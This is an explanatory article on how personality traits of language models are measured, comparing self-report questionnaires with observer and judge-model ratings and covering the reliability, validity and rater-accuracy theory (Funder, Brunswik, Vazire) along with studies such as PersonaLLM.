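# Observer-rated and behavioral assessment of personality traits in language models

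## What a trait score for a language model is and how one can be obtained

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Since about 2022, researchers have tried to measure the personality of these models, mostly with instruments that psychologists developed for people. They usually have the model fill in a personality questionnaire about itself. Observer-rated and behavioral assessment instead uses what the model writes or does in tasks other than describing itself. Both methods produce a trait score, a number that places the model between the low and high ends of a trait.

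In *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023) use a definition from psychology, in which a trait is a stable internal characteristic inferred from a person's patterns of behavior, attitudes, feelings and habits. Whether a program has such characteristics is an open question. Song and colleagues set emotions and consciousness aside and ask only whether a model shows consistent, quantifiable patterns of behavior. Most of the research uses the Big Five, a set of broad traits on which each person falls somewhere between low and high: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a proneness to worry and other negative emotion).

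### Four ways to score agreeableness

One example is measuring the agreeableness of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Agreeableness is the trait of people who trust, cooperate and help, and GPT-5 is the subject model, meaning the model being assessed.

The researcher can ask GPT-5 to rate itself. A questionnaire presents short statements with a rating scale, called a Likert scale, that usually has five steps from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". In the item set that Song and colleagues used, "Trust others" counts toward agreeableness and "Yell at people" counts against it, so "very accurate" earns 5 points for the first and 1 point for the second. The trait score is the average over all the items for that trait. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports such a self-report score for GPT-5 on the Big Five Inventory, a standard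 questionnaire. GPT-5 averaged 4.27 over 20 runs, compared with 3.66 for a human comparison group.

Alternatively, the researcher collects a behavioral sample, such as GPT-5's replies to fifty users who want help with a complaint, a poem or a spreadsheet. A reader then rates, on a five-point scale, how cooperative or altruistic the writer seems. This is called an observer rating. The reader may be a person or a second language model, called a judge model.

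A program can also count the words of thanks, insults and first-person pronouns in the same fifty replies. Repeating the count gives the same result, but the count can serve as a measure of agreeableness only if someone has shown that the counted words correlate with the trait.

A researcher can also describe a situation to the model and record which response it chooses. For example, if a user blames GPT-5 for the user's own mistake, the model could correct the user, apologize anyway, or fix the problem without comment. The researcher decides beforehand which option counts as more agreeable, as in the situational judgment tests employers give to job applicants.

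These procedures yield numbers in different units. A self-rating of 4.27 and two words of thanks per hundred neither agree nor disagree. To compare methods, researchers apply both to many subjects and compute a correlation,

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(X,Y)}{s_X\, s_Y},$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the two sets of scores and $s_X$, $s_Y$ their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1. At $r = .50$, one measure accounts for a quarter ($r^2$) of the variation in the other. Note that $r$ ignores level: if a judge model rates every subject half a point too kindly, the correlation does not move. Note also that a single model with one score per method gives a single point, and no correlation at all. Somebody has to decide what the "many subjects" are, and a good deal of what follows hangs on that decision.

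### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not random error. For questionnaires the customary estimate is Cronbach's alpha. With $k$ items,

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{s_T^2}\right),$$

where $s_i^2$ is the variance of item $i$ across subjects and $s_T^2$ the variance of the total score. If the items rise and fall together, the total varies much more than the items do separately, and alpha approaches 1. An alpha of .80 means, under the usual assumptions, that about 80 percent of the variation in the total is consistent across items and the rest is noise. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, cite .70 as adequate and report more than .80 for every Big Five trait in the models they tested.

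The corresponding statistic for raters is the intraclass correlation. One common version divides the variance between the things rated by the sum of that variance and the variance due to raters and error. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) used three judge models to read 3,473 accounts of a workday written by seven subject models and rate each writer for signs of attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). ADHD is not a Big Five trait, but it poses the same measurement problem. The intraclass correlation was .90, so nine tenths of the variation in a single judge's ratings reflected differences between the accounts, and one tenth reflected the judges and error.

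High reliability is compatible with measuring the wrong thing. Three judge models that share a prejudice in favor of long answers will agree with one another very well. Validity concerns whether the score reflects the trait that it is supposed to reflect, and psychologists look for it in several places. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, went through them for 18 models:

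- Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same trait. They gave each model two Big Five questionnaires, and for GPT-4o the matching scales correlated at .90 on average.
- Discriminant validity is the absence of strong correlation between measures of traits that should differ. If agreeableness on one questionnaire tracks extraversion on the other almost as well as it tracks agreeableness, the scales may be picking up general pleasantness. They wanted the matching correlations to exceed the non-matching ones by at least .40 on average; GPT-4o managed .48.
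- Criterion validity is the relation of the score to something outside the test that theory connects with the trait. Agreeable people are less aggressive, so they checked whether agreeableness correlated negatively with aggression.

The aggression scores, however, came from another questionnaire, which the same model answered in the same format. A strong negative correlation between the two shows only that the model answers questionnaires coherently. We would need a record of hostile or cooperative behavior to conclude more. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) obtained alphas of .93 and above for self-report scales that barely correlated with people's ratings of the same models' replies.

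### What the score describes

"GPT-5 has an agreeableness of 4.27" is shorthand for a statement about GPT-5 in a certain condition, and the literature uses the same name for at least three conditions.

A trait score can describe the default assistant, which is the model as it behaves when it hasn't been told to play a character. It can also describe a persona, which is a character or trait profile that a prompt instructs the model to adopt, such as "you are a blunt, suspicious landlord." A score for the landlord mostly measures how well the model follows the instruction. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human Psychology*, likewise separate using models to simulate people from assessing the models themselves, and warn that the two need different standards of evaluation.

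Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues measured both conditions, and the gap is instructive. On their ADHD scale of 0 to 36, models with a strong-ADHD persona gave themselves 29.0 and the judges gave them 20.0. Without a persona, the models still gave themselves 14.7, while the judges saw almost nothing in their writing and gave 2.2. Self-report ran well above the observer rating in both conditions, by 9.0 points for the persona and by 12.5 for the default assistant. The two methods also placed the default assistant differently among the personas: its self-report came nearest to that of a moderate-ADHD persona (18.5), its observer rating to that of a low-ADHD persona (0.35). (Even the default condition asked for a first-person account of a workday, which invites some invention.)

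Finally, a rating from the start of a conversation may not hold at its end, and a rating from one conversation may not hold for the next. In a second experiment, the same group had models talk with a neutral partner for 18 turns and took scores along the way. Between turn 6 and turn 18, the observer rating of the strong-ADHD persona fell by 3.5 points, while the self-report score rose by 0.2. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) proposes treating a model's trait as a distribution over many runs, with a mean and a variance, which at least includes the spread in the result.

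### Differences between personas and differences between models

Back to the "many subjects." There are two obvious ways to get them. A researcher can take one model and give it hundreds of personas, or take many models and leave each in its default state. Both designs yield a correlation between, say, self-report and observer rating, and papers may describe both as convergent validity. They are different quantities. In simplified form, write the score of model $m$ under persona $p$ as

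$$X_{mp} = \mu + M_m + P_p + e_{mp},$$

with $\mu$ the overall mean, $M_m$ the contribution of the model, $P_p$ that of the persona and $e_{mp}$ the remainder. Hold the model fixed and vary the persona, and the correlation between two methods depends on whether they agree about $P$. Hold the persona fixed (or absent) and vary the model, and it depends on whether they agree about $M$. Nothing forces the one agreement to resemble the other. A judge could sort saints from bullies without error and still be unable to tell which of two polite commercial assistants is the more agreeable.

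The two components also differ greatly in size. In the workday experiment of Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, the persona condition explained 92.3 percent of the variance in self-report and 89.5 percent in observer ratings, while the choice of model explained 0.3 and 2.6 percent. This is partly due to the design, because the researchers chose personas from opposite ends of the scale, but prompted personas do tend to differ widely. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), which gave eight models 1,144 personas each, reports group differences of more than six standard deviations for some of them. In research on human personality, two standard deviations would be considered huge. Any method can easily detect differences of that size.

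Default assistants give a method much less variation to detect. In the comparison that includes GPT-5, self-rated agreeableness was 4.24 for GPT-3.5, 4.27 for GPT-4o and 4.27 for GPT-5, with standard deviations over the 20 runs between 0.13 and 0.32. The standard error of each mean is roughly 0.03 to 0.07, so the 0.03 gap between GPT-3.5 and the other two models is no larger than the noise. Other traits vary more (extraversion went from 3.78 for GPT-3.5 to 3.10 for GPT-5), but a correlation across default models will generally be based on small differences between a few models.

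Serapio-García and colleagues computed their correlations across personas. Their 1,250 "response profiles" per model combine 50 short biographies ("I like to remodel homes") with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answers. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) object in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* that this resembles asking one person to impersonate many others, then declaring the test valid because the impersonations are consistent. The objection seems right if the claim is about the model's own traits. It is weaker if the aim is to find out whether a model can play distinct characters consistently, since a population of personas is the right one for that question. Contreras used the other design, with 25 models and no personas.

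### Why researchers looked beyond self-report

Self-report is easy to collect, so the case for other methods has to start with its flaws. One flaw is that the score depends partly on the question format. Gupta and colleagues gave the same 300 items to ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models, all now old, in three formats that earlier papers had used: lettered options, numbered options, and a request for a number from 1 to 5 with no options listed. ChatGPT's agreeableness scores were 3.72, 3.08 and 2.68, respectively. Reversing the direction of the number scale changed the last score to 3.22. For ChatGPT, 29 of 30 comparisons between formats or option orders showed a statistically significant difference. The items have no correct answers that could be used to pick the best format.

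In tests by Song and colleagues, GPT-NeoX-20B, a still older model, answered "very accurate" to 98.9 percent of the items, regardless of what they described. Because some items count for a trait and others against it, these answers produced an agreeableness score of 2.89, which looks ordinary because it is near the middle of the scale. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and Dorner, 2023) likewise found that models' answers to pairs such as "I am introverted" and its opposite differ systematically from people's. Serapio-García and colleagues reported that larger models tuned to follow instructions answer more consistently, though a model that is consistent across items may still be affected by the order of the options.

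A different problem with better models is that they favor socially desirable answers. When Salecha and colleagues put one question in each prompt, GPT-4 scored 3.64 on agreeableness; with twenty questions in a prompt, it scored 4.41. The other desirable traits also rose, and neuroticism fell. They attribute this to a batch of items being recognizable as a personality test. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) examined nine newer models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families, each playing 50 personas, and compared instructions to answer honestly with instructions to make a good impression. On rating scales, all 45 combinations of model and trait shifted significantly in the desirable direction. When the models instead had to choose between two equally desirable statements, only 4 of the 45 did, though the scores recovered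 the assigned personas somewhat less well. A better format can thus remove much of the distortion, at least the part that an explicit instruction produces.

Some questionnaire items describe things that don't apply to a language model, and changing the format doesn't fix them. The questionnaire that Gupta and colleagues used includes "Like to tidy up" and "Do a lot in my spare time." A chat assistant has no room to tidy and no spare time, so its answers to these items can't be checked against its behavior. One remedy is to write new items. *LMLPA* (2024), for example, combines an open-ended questionnaire made for language models with an AI rater. But even well-chosen items work only if the model can report its own tendencies, and Gupta and colleagues doubt that anyone has shown that it can.

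### From an impression to a disposition

Observer ratings don't depend on the model's self-knowledge, but they can be interpreted in different ways. Suppose readers give fifty GPT-5 replies an average of 4.5 for agreeableness. On the weakest interpretation, the score describes the text and means that people who read these replies find the writer agreeable. This claim needs little evidence beyond agreement among the readers, and it holds whatever made the replies agreeable, whether training, a line in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) or fifty unusually polite users.

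On the strongest reading, the system has a stable disposition to act agreeably, and this disposition produces the replies. Okada and colleagues make a much weaker claim about questionnaire scores, which they interpret as response tendencies under standardized prompts. To claim more from an observer rating, a researcher would have to show that new replies to the same requests earn about the same score. The model would also have to keep its rank relative to other models when the task changes, including on tasks where agreeableness has a drawback, such as telling an insistent user that their plan is bad. Finally, the ratings would have to hold up after controlling for length and cheerful formatting, and predict behavior that the raters never saw.

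Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues asked five psychologists to rate 20 of the workday accounts without knowing the personas. The averaged human and machine ratings agreed at .95, although with so few accounts the confidence interval ran from .57 to .99. This is good evidence that the judge models rate the text much as psychologists do. It cannot establish a disposition of the subject models, because in 18 of the 20 accounts a prompt had specified the level of ADHD to show.

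## When an observer can judge a trait accurately

The theory of accurate trait judgment that researchers now apply to language models comes from psychologists' work on people. Someone who calls a colleague conscientious may have noticed a real trait, may be repeating a stereotype, or may just like the colleague. W. W. Norton's *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, part of a textbook by the psychologist David Funder, gives two tests of a judgment, which are whether several judges agree on it and whether it predicts behavior. For example, a student whom friends and parents call conscientious should turn up on time for class over the next three semesters. A judgment that passes both tests is probably accurate, but it could still be wrong.

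### From trait to judgment in four steps

Funder's Realistic Accuracy Model, from 1995, explains how a trait can be judged accurately. It assumes that traits are real attributes of a person and describes four steps from a trait to an accurate rating: relevance, availability, detection and utilization. The model could also be applied to a chatbot's conscientiousness, meaning its care and thoroughness.

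1. The trait has to produce relevant behavior. A request for a limerick gives a chatbot little occasion to be careful or careless. A request to merge two customer lists with conflicting entries gives it plenty.
2. The behavior has to be available to the observer. Suppose the chatbot compares the totals before and after the merge, but in a log that the interface hides. A rater who gets only the final message can't give credit for the check.
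3. The observer has to detect it. The final message may mention that 14 rows had conflicting addresses and need a decision, and a rater on the fortieth transcript of the afternoon may skim past that line.
4. The observer has to use it correctly. One rater reads the 14 unresolved rows as sloppiness, although the chatbot flagged them where it could have guessed. Another gives high marks because the reply has neat headings.

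Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, stress that an accurate judgment needs all four steps. If each step preserved 80 percent of the information about the trait and the losses multiplied, only $.8^4 \approx .41$ of it would reach the rating. The steps also help locate the cause of an inaccurate rating. Better instructions may stop raters from skimming or from rewarding headings, but they don't help when the sample, such as a set of limericks, contains little evidence of the trait.

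Funder also wrote that accuracy depends on a good judge, a good target, a good trait and good information. Connelly and Ones note that researchers have had trouble establishing who is a good judge or a good target. Researchers have had more success with traits and information, so most of the usable findings concern those two.

### How a judge can be consistent and wrong

The last step, using the evidence correctly, is the subject of an older theory. The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured judgment as a lens, with the criterion, which the judge wants to know but cannot observe directly, on one side and the judgment on the other. Between them are the cues, the only evidence the judge has. The Brunswik Society (2025) explains that each cue has an ecological validity, which is how strongly it relates to the criterion, and a utilization, which is how strongly it relates to the judgment. A good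 judge relies on each cue roughly in proportion to its ecological validity.

The lens model equation splits the accuracy of a judge, $r_a$, into parts:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

Here $R_e$ is how well the cues predict the criterion when given the best possible weights. $R_s$ is how consistently the judge applies their own weights. $G$ is the correlation between the predictions from the two sets of weights, so it shows whether the judge uses the right cues. $C$ measures any agreement between criterion and judgment that the weighted cues don't account for, and setting it to zero is often a reasonable start.

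Suppose the criterion is the accuracy of the chatbot's finished work, as an auditor would establish it, and the cues are flagged conflicts, headings and length. The cues are fairly informative ($R_e = .70$) and the rater is very consistent ($R_s = .95$), but the rater mostly rewards headings, which have little to do with accuracy ($G = .20$). Then $r_a = .70 \times .95 \times .20 = .13$. A second rater with the same weights and consistency would agree with the first at about $.95^2 = .90$, if their random errors are independent. A reliability study would therefore find excellent agreement, even though the ratings are nearly worthless as a measure of conscientiousness.

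Observers can rely on the wrong cues even when better ones are available. In a study of rapport that the Brunswik Society (2022) summarizes, fifty seconds of an interaction contained fairly good evidence of how much rapport the participants reported. Yet the judges' accuracy was only .20 to .30, and they relied most on how expressive the participants were. A rater who mistakes a chatbot's exclamation marks for warmth would be making a similar error.

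### What the self knows better, and what others do

The theory so far covers only the observer, but comparing observers with self-report also requires knowing how well subjects judge themselves. *Who Knows What About a Person?* (Vazire, 2010) proposes that this depends on the trait's visibility and evaluativeness. Visibility is how much the trait shows in outward behavior, so talkativeness is more visible than anxiety. Evaluativeness is how much it matters socially to be high or low on the trait. Intelligence is more evaluative than talkativeness, since more people mind being called stupid than being called quiet. The paper's self-other knowledge asymmetry model predicts that people judge themselves better than others do on traits that are hard to see, and that others judge them better on highly evaluative traits.

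She had 165 people rate themselves, and four friends and up to four strangers also rated each of them. She then tested the participants to get a measure that didn't depend on these ratings. Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010) lists an IQ test, a leaderless group discussion and a stress test among the tasks. In the stress test, participants gave a speech to a stern experimenter about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, and coders counted nervous movements of the hands and mouth.

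Self-ratings were more accurate than friends' ratings for anxiety and self-esteem, but less accurate for intelligence and creativity. There was no difference for assertiveness and talkativeness, which is somewhat at odds with Vazire's essay for the National Humanities Center, *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), where she also expects people who know us well to judge our overt behavior better than we do. W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, also from Funder's textbook, reports a study that supports her expectation, in which acquaintances predicted participants' later assertiveness and talkativeness in the laboratory better than the participants did. But when Vazire and Mehl, in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, compared both kinds of rating with daily behavior captured in four days of intermittent sound recordings, the two were about equally accurate overall, with self-ratings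 better for arguing and others' ratings better for attending class.

On evaluative traits, friends gave participants more favorable ratings than the participants gave themselves. But the friends got the order right, giving the most intelligent participants the highest ratings. Some participants rated themselves too high and others too low, and in an essay for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire writes that the self-ratings had almost no relationship to reality.

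Most of the traits that developers care about in an assistant, such as helpfulness, honesty and patience, are highly evaluative. By analogy with people, outsiders should judge these traits better than the model does. The analogy fits the outcome better than the cause. Vazire explains people's errors about themselves by how much they have at stake in their self-image. The nearest equivalent in a language model is the shift toward desirable answers that Salecha and colleagues found when a prompt was recognizable as a personality test, and this shift can occur without a self-image.

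### The figures from 263 samples

Connelly and Ones quantified much of this by pooling 263 samples with more than 44,000 people. They compared observers' ratings with each other and with self-ratings, and compared both kinds of rating with performance at school and work. The table gives correlations for a single observer, and emotional stability is the reverse of neuroticism.

| Trait | Two observers | Self and observer | Self and stranger | Two strangers, text only | Job performance from self-rating | Job performance from observer rating |
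|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .43 | .41 | .22 | .23 | .11 | .11 |
| Conscientiousness | .36 | .37 | .13 | .13 | .20 | .29 |
| Openness | .32 | .34 | .12 | .11 | .04 | .22 |
| Emotional stability | .33 | .34 | .08 | .09 | .11 | .17 |
| Agreeableness | .32 | .29 | .09 | .18 | .11 | .17 |

(The last two columns include a correction for error in the measure of job performance. The others are as observed.)

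Two observers of the same person agree only modestly, even on extraversion, the most visible trait. The usual remedy is to average over several of them. If one observer has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ observers has

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}.$$

At $r = .30$, it takes ten observers for the reliability of their average rating to exceed .80. Averaging removes the quirks of individual observers, but it can't supply behavior that none of them saw, which is the larger problem for strangers. Connelly and Ones estimated how closely observers' ratings would match self-ratings if the observers detected and used every cue available to them. The estimates were .80 to .91 for family members, depending on the trait, and .22 to .43 for strangers. Ten judge models that read the same fifty replies are in the position of strangers, because they all see the same narrow sample of behavior.

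Agreement between strangers was lowest when they judged people from text, lower than from voice recordings or a look at someone's bedroom. Chatbot research consists almost entirely of reading, but there are two reasons not to apply the text-only estimates to it. They rest on three or four samples and about 240 people. More importantly, a person's messages leave out their voice, face and most of their day, while a chatbot's messages leave out much less because writing is most of what it does.

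Agreement with self-ratings is also a strange standard for judging observers when self-report is the method in doubt. Predicting performance avoids that problem, and observers did well at it. One observer's rating of conscientiousness predicted job performance at .29, compared with .20 for a self-rating. For academic achievement, the figure was .41, compared with .25 or .18 for self-ratings, depending on which earlier review is used. Adding the self-rating to the observer's rating raised the figure for job performance only to .31.

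The evidence for these differences is limited. The observer figures for job performance come from seven samples with 1,190 people, and the self-ratings come from different studies. The observers were also mostly colleagues, who had watched the person at work. Familiarity with the workplace may not fully explain their advantage, because Connelly and Ones cite one study of 97 people in which ratings by friends from outside work also predicted better than self-ratings. Observers had no advantage in predicting first impressions on strangers, and self-ratings predicted better in two studies of daily emotions.

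### The argument for observers

Researchers who prefer observer ratings for language models rely, usually without spelling it out, on four premises:

1. Traits show in behavior.
2. Observers see enough of that behavior.
3. The model has no better access to its own dispositions than observers have.
4. Training shapes the model's self-description separately from its conduct.

An observer can rate a trait accurately if the trait shows in behavior and the observer sees enough of that behavior. If a model has no special access to its own traits, its self-reports lack the advantage that people's self-reports have about their inner lives. If training shapes how a model describes itself separately from how it behaves, there is also reason to distrust what it writes about itself.

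Vazire's anxiety result is an obvious problem for the claim that traits show in behavior, because people can feel anxious without looking it. A language model might likewise have an internal state resembling worry that training has kept out of its replies, and a rater would then wrongly score it low on neuroticism. Narrowing what the score describes answers this objection. On the behavioral definition that Song and colleagues use, a state with no effect on any output is not a trait. An observer's neuroticism score then describes only expressed worry and is not evidence about the model's inner condition.

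In most studies, observers see only a few dozen replies to prompts that a researcher made up. This puts them in the position of strangers, who tend to judge traits poorly. Researchers can observe a model more thoroughly than anyone can observe a person, because they can run it through ten thousand situations, repeat each one, and read every word. But they can't be sure that the situations resemble real use. Brunswik argued that researchers should sample situations as well as people, so that the conditions in a study represent the conditions they want to generalize to. Dhami (2004) examines whether that demand still matters for research in cognitive psychology. It clearly matters for chatbots, but most outside researchers lack the records of real conversations that developers hold. Observers could see enough to judge a model's traits accurately, but the argument that they judged accurately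 in a particular study requires that they did see enough.

The claim that a model has no special access to its own traits is the hardest to settle. The same network produces a model's self-description and its behavior, so the self-description might draw on information that no transcript contains, and training that instills a tendency might also leave the model able to describe it. But a shared source doesn't guarantee access. People can't report on their digestive enzymes, even though the same body produces their speech. A model that starts a conversation without a record of earlier ones also lacks the personal history that Vazire counts among the things people know best about themselves. Neither point proves that special access is absent. In a direct test, the subject model would predict its own behavior in new situations, and a second model would make the same predictions from records of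 the subject's past behavior. If the subject's predictions were consistently more accurate, the claim would be false for those behaviors, and self-report would deserve some weight alongside observer ratings.

Prompting, which is easier to study than training, can also make a model's self-description differ from its behavior. In *Beyond Self-Reports*, Huang and Hadfi (2025) gave personas to copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The copies' self-reports matched their assigned traits almost perfectly (.93 to .97), but the correlation between self-reports and human ratings of the resulting dialogues ranged from .79 for extraversion to −.25 for openness. There were few human ratings, and every copy had a persona, so the result doesn't apply directly to default assistants. Contreras's study of 25 default models is more relevant to them, and it found that self-reports barely matched people's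 ratings.

There is a fair case against dismissing self-report outright. A developer who trains a model to call itself patient normally trains it to be patient too, and the .79 for extraversion suggests that these two separate processes sometimes give matching results. But self-report can't replace observation, because someone has to observe the model's behavior to find out whether the training changed both its self-description and its conduct.

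### A model that is curt only in long coding sessions

Suppose a chatbot is warm and patient in ordinary conversation, but after two hours of debugging it replies only "Fixed. Run it again" and stops answering when the user asks why. Raters read fifty short conversations and give it 4.5 out of 5 for agreeableness. Their ratings agree closely and are accurate for the conversations they read, but those conversations don't show how the chatbot behaves in long debugging sessions.

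The failure is at the first of Funder's steps, because short conversations don't produce the relevant behavior. More careful raters or fifty thousand more short conversations won't reveal it, but sampling conversations from real use might. If long coding sessions make up 10 percent of conversations, a random sample of fifty will contain none of them with probability $.9^{50} \approx .005$. If they make up 1 percent, that probability rises to $.99^{50} \approx .61$, so the sample will probably miss them.

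Averaging all the ratings can hide the pattern even when a study includes the sessions. If 10 percent of conversations are rated 2 and the rest 4.5, the mean is 4.25, which still suggests a pleasant assistant, though a programmer who works with it all day would disagree. To catch the pattern, a study has to report scores by type of task and by conversation length, and raters have to read the late turns as well as the openings.

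Self-report would have been more accurate than the observers' ratings only if the model could say, without having seen a long coding session, that its replies grow terse late in debugging. That would be evidence that it has special access to its own tendencies. A model asked in a fresh conversation whether it is ever curt has no coding session to consult. At the end of a long session it can consult the transcript, but so could an outside reader. For any study built on short conversations, the example therefore refutes the premise that observers see enough. It doesn't affect the other three premises.

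A rater can't tell what a model's terse replies mean from their length alone, and also needs to see the user's side of the conversation. A programmer who has spent two hours on a bug may want a very short answer without pleasantries, in which case short replies are considerate. Short replies that ignore the user's questions are harder to excuse.

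## People rating personality from text that a model wrote

Researchers who use human raters first have to decide what the raters will read, since a short reply can be rude or considerate depending on the request. The text can be a story, an answer to a set question, or a conversation in which a script supplies the user's turns. The script keeps those turns the same for every model. Otherwise, a model might get lower ratings because its users happened to be ruder.

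The researcher then removes names and other clues to the source, shuffles the texts, and asks raters to judge the writer's personality. Some researchers tell the raters that an AI wrote the text. The rating form may have a single five-point scale for each trait, with a description of the trait beside it, or may be a full questionnaire about the writer. Finally, the researcher averages the ratings of each text or has the raters vote on whether the writer is high or low on a trait.

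### Recovering a persona and describing a default assistant

If a prompt told the model to be introverted, then "introverted" is the right answer, and researchers can count how often raters give it. A wrong answer could mean that the raters missed the signs of introversion or that the model didn't write any. The success rate therefore depends on both how well the model expresses the trait and how well the raters recognize it.

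A default assistant has no known correct trait scores. If raters give GPT-5 an average of 3.9 for extraversion, researchers can only check that score indirectly, such as by testing whether the raters agree and whether their ratings predict other behavior. Researchers using human raters have usually studied personas instead.

### An early test with 32 stories

*PersonaLLM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) assigned 320 personas to each of two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each persona's prompt named one end of every Big Five trait, such as "extroverted" or "introverted", and there were ten personas for each of the 32 possible combinations. The personas answered the 44-item Big Five Inventory and then wrote an 800-word personal story, in which they were told not to mention their traits explicitly.

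GPT-3.5 mostly failed to follow that instruction. A word search found trait terms in 97 percent of its stories and in 32 percent of GPT-4's. People therefore rated only GPT-4's stories, one for each combination, chosen from those in which the search found no trait terms. Five people rated each story without knowing its source, and five rated it knowing that an AI had written it. The raters were 39 Americans recruited through the online research platform Prolific, and they read the stories in batches of eight.

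The raters scored the writer from 1 to 5 on each trait. Jiang and colleagues counted 4 and 5 as "high" and 1 and 2 as "low", then compared these labels with the prompt. Individual raters who didn't know that a model wrote the stories were right 68 percent of the time for extraversion, 51 percent for agreeableness and close to 50 percent for the other traits. Half the personas were high on each trait, so always answering "high" would have been right 50 percent of the time. A majority vote among the five raters was right for 84 percent of the stories on extraversion and 69 percent on agreeableness, and it was also more accurate than individual raters on the other three traits.

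The improvement for extraversion is about what voting should produce. If five independent raters are each right 68 percent of the time, their majority is right 81 percent of the time. For agreeableness, individual ratings were right 51 percent of the time, so the majority should be right only 52 percent of the time, but it was right 69 percent of the time. Ratings of 3 probably explain the difference, because they can't match either label and would count as individual errors without adding a vote for the wrong side. Agreeableness may have been easier to see than the 51 percent suggests, though 69 percent of 32 stories is only 22 stories, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 51 to 82 percent.

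The table shows results for GPT-4's personas. The second column gives the difference in self-report scores between high and low personas, in standard deviations. The next two columns give the correlation between people's ratings and the personas' self-report scores.

| Trait | Self-report difference | Correlation, source unknown | Correlation, AI disclosed | Word categories shared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
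| Extraversion | 5.47 | .64 | .42 | 10 of 18 |
| Agreeableness | 4.22 | .33 | .32 | 13 of 23 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.39 | .26 | .20 | 11 of 31 |
| Neuroticism | 5.17 | .23 | .17 | 15 of 27 |
| Openness | 6.30 | .22 | not significant | 17 of 36 |

Openness had the largest difference in self-report and the weakest correlation with people's ratings. The questionnaire answers followed the prompt almost perfectly, but readers could barely detect the trait in the stories. The stories may have contained some evidence of personality that people missed. When GPT-4 judged the same stories, it was right 97 percent of the time for extraversion, 69 percent for conscientiousness and 68 percent for agreeableness. However, GPT-4 was judging its own writing, so it may have benefited from associations shared by the writer and the judge.

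Knowing that an AI wrote the stories lowered the correlation for extraversion from .64 to .42. The changes for agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism are small enough to be due to chance. Raters who knew also found the stories less personal (3.99 compared with 4.32 out of 5), but about equally readable and believable. Their comments were kinder. Raters who didn't know speculated more about the author as a person, and one decided that the author "must have taken drugs".

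The last column of the table comes from a separate analysis of word use. Jiang and colleagues ran all the stories through Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that counts words in categories such as anxiety and achievement. They correlated 81 of its measures with the assigned traits in the stories and with self-reported traits in essays by 2,467 people. Of the 18 categories that correlated with extraversion in the essays, 10 also did in GPT-4's stories. GPT-3.5's stories matched the essays on more categories for extraversion (16 of 18) and agreeableness (16 of 23), but on only 1 of 31 for conscientiousness and 2 of 36 for openness.

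Neurotic personas used more anxiety words, as neurotic people do. Conscientious personas used more achievement words, but conscientious people did not, so the models may have been writing a stereotype of conscientious people. The comparison is rough because the human texts were stream-of-consciousness essays, while the models wrote stories, many of which still contained trait terms.

### Why the number of raters matters

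A majority vote helped because individual raters make different mistakes. Averaging helps for the same reason, and the formula given earlier for the reliability of an average, known as the Spearman-Brown formula, follows from a simple model of a rating. Suppose that each rating is the sum of $T$, the score that raters would give the text on average, and an error $e$ that is specific to the rater. The reliability of one rater is the share of the variance that comes from $T$:

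$$r = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

Averaging over $k$ raters doesn't change $T$. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and their variance falls to $\sigma_e^2/k$. The reliability of the average is therefore

$$r_k = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_e^2/k} = \frac{k\sigma_T^2}{k\sigma_T^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $\sigma_T^2+\sigma_e^2$ replaces $\sigma_T^2$ with $r$ and $\sigma_e^2$ with $1-r$:

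$$r_k = \frac{kr}{kr+1-r} = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

With a single-rater reliability of .30, three raters reach $.90/1.60 = .56$, five reach $1.50/2.20 = .68$ and ten reach $3.00/3.70 = .81$.

Papers don't always make clear whether a reliability figure describes one rater or the average of several. In *Exploring a Gamified Personality Assessment Method through Interaction with LLM Agents*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2025) had four doctoral students in personality psychology rate 42 people who had played a game against chatbots. The paper gives the raters' intraclass correlations as .839 to .956 in one place and .567 to .844 in another. The Spearman-Brown formula with $k = 4$ turns .567 into .84 and .844 into .956, so the lower range apparently describes a single rater and the higher range the average of four.

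Low reliability also weakens the correlation between the ratings and any other measure. If the error-free versions of two measures correlate at $\rho$, and the measures have reliabilities $r_x$ and $r_y$, the observed correlation will be about

$$r_{xy} = \rho\sqrt{r_x r_y}.$$

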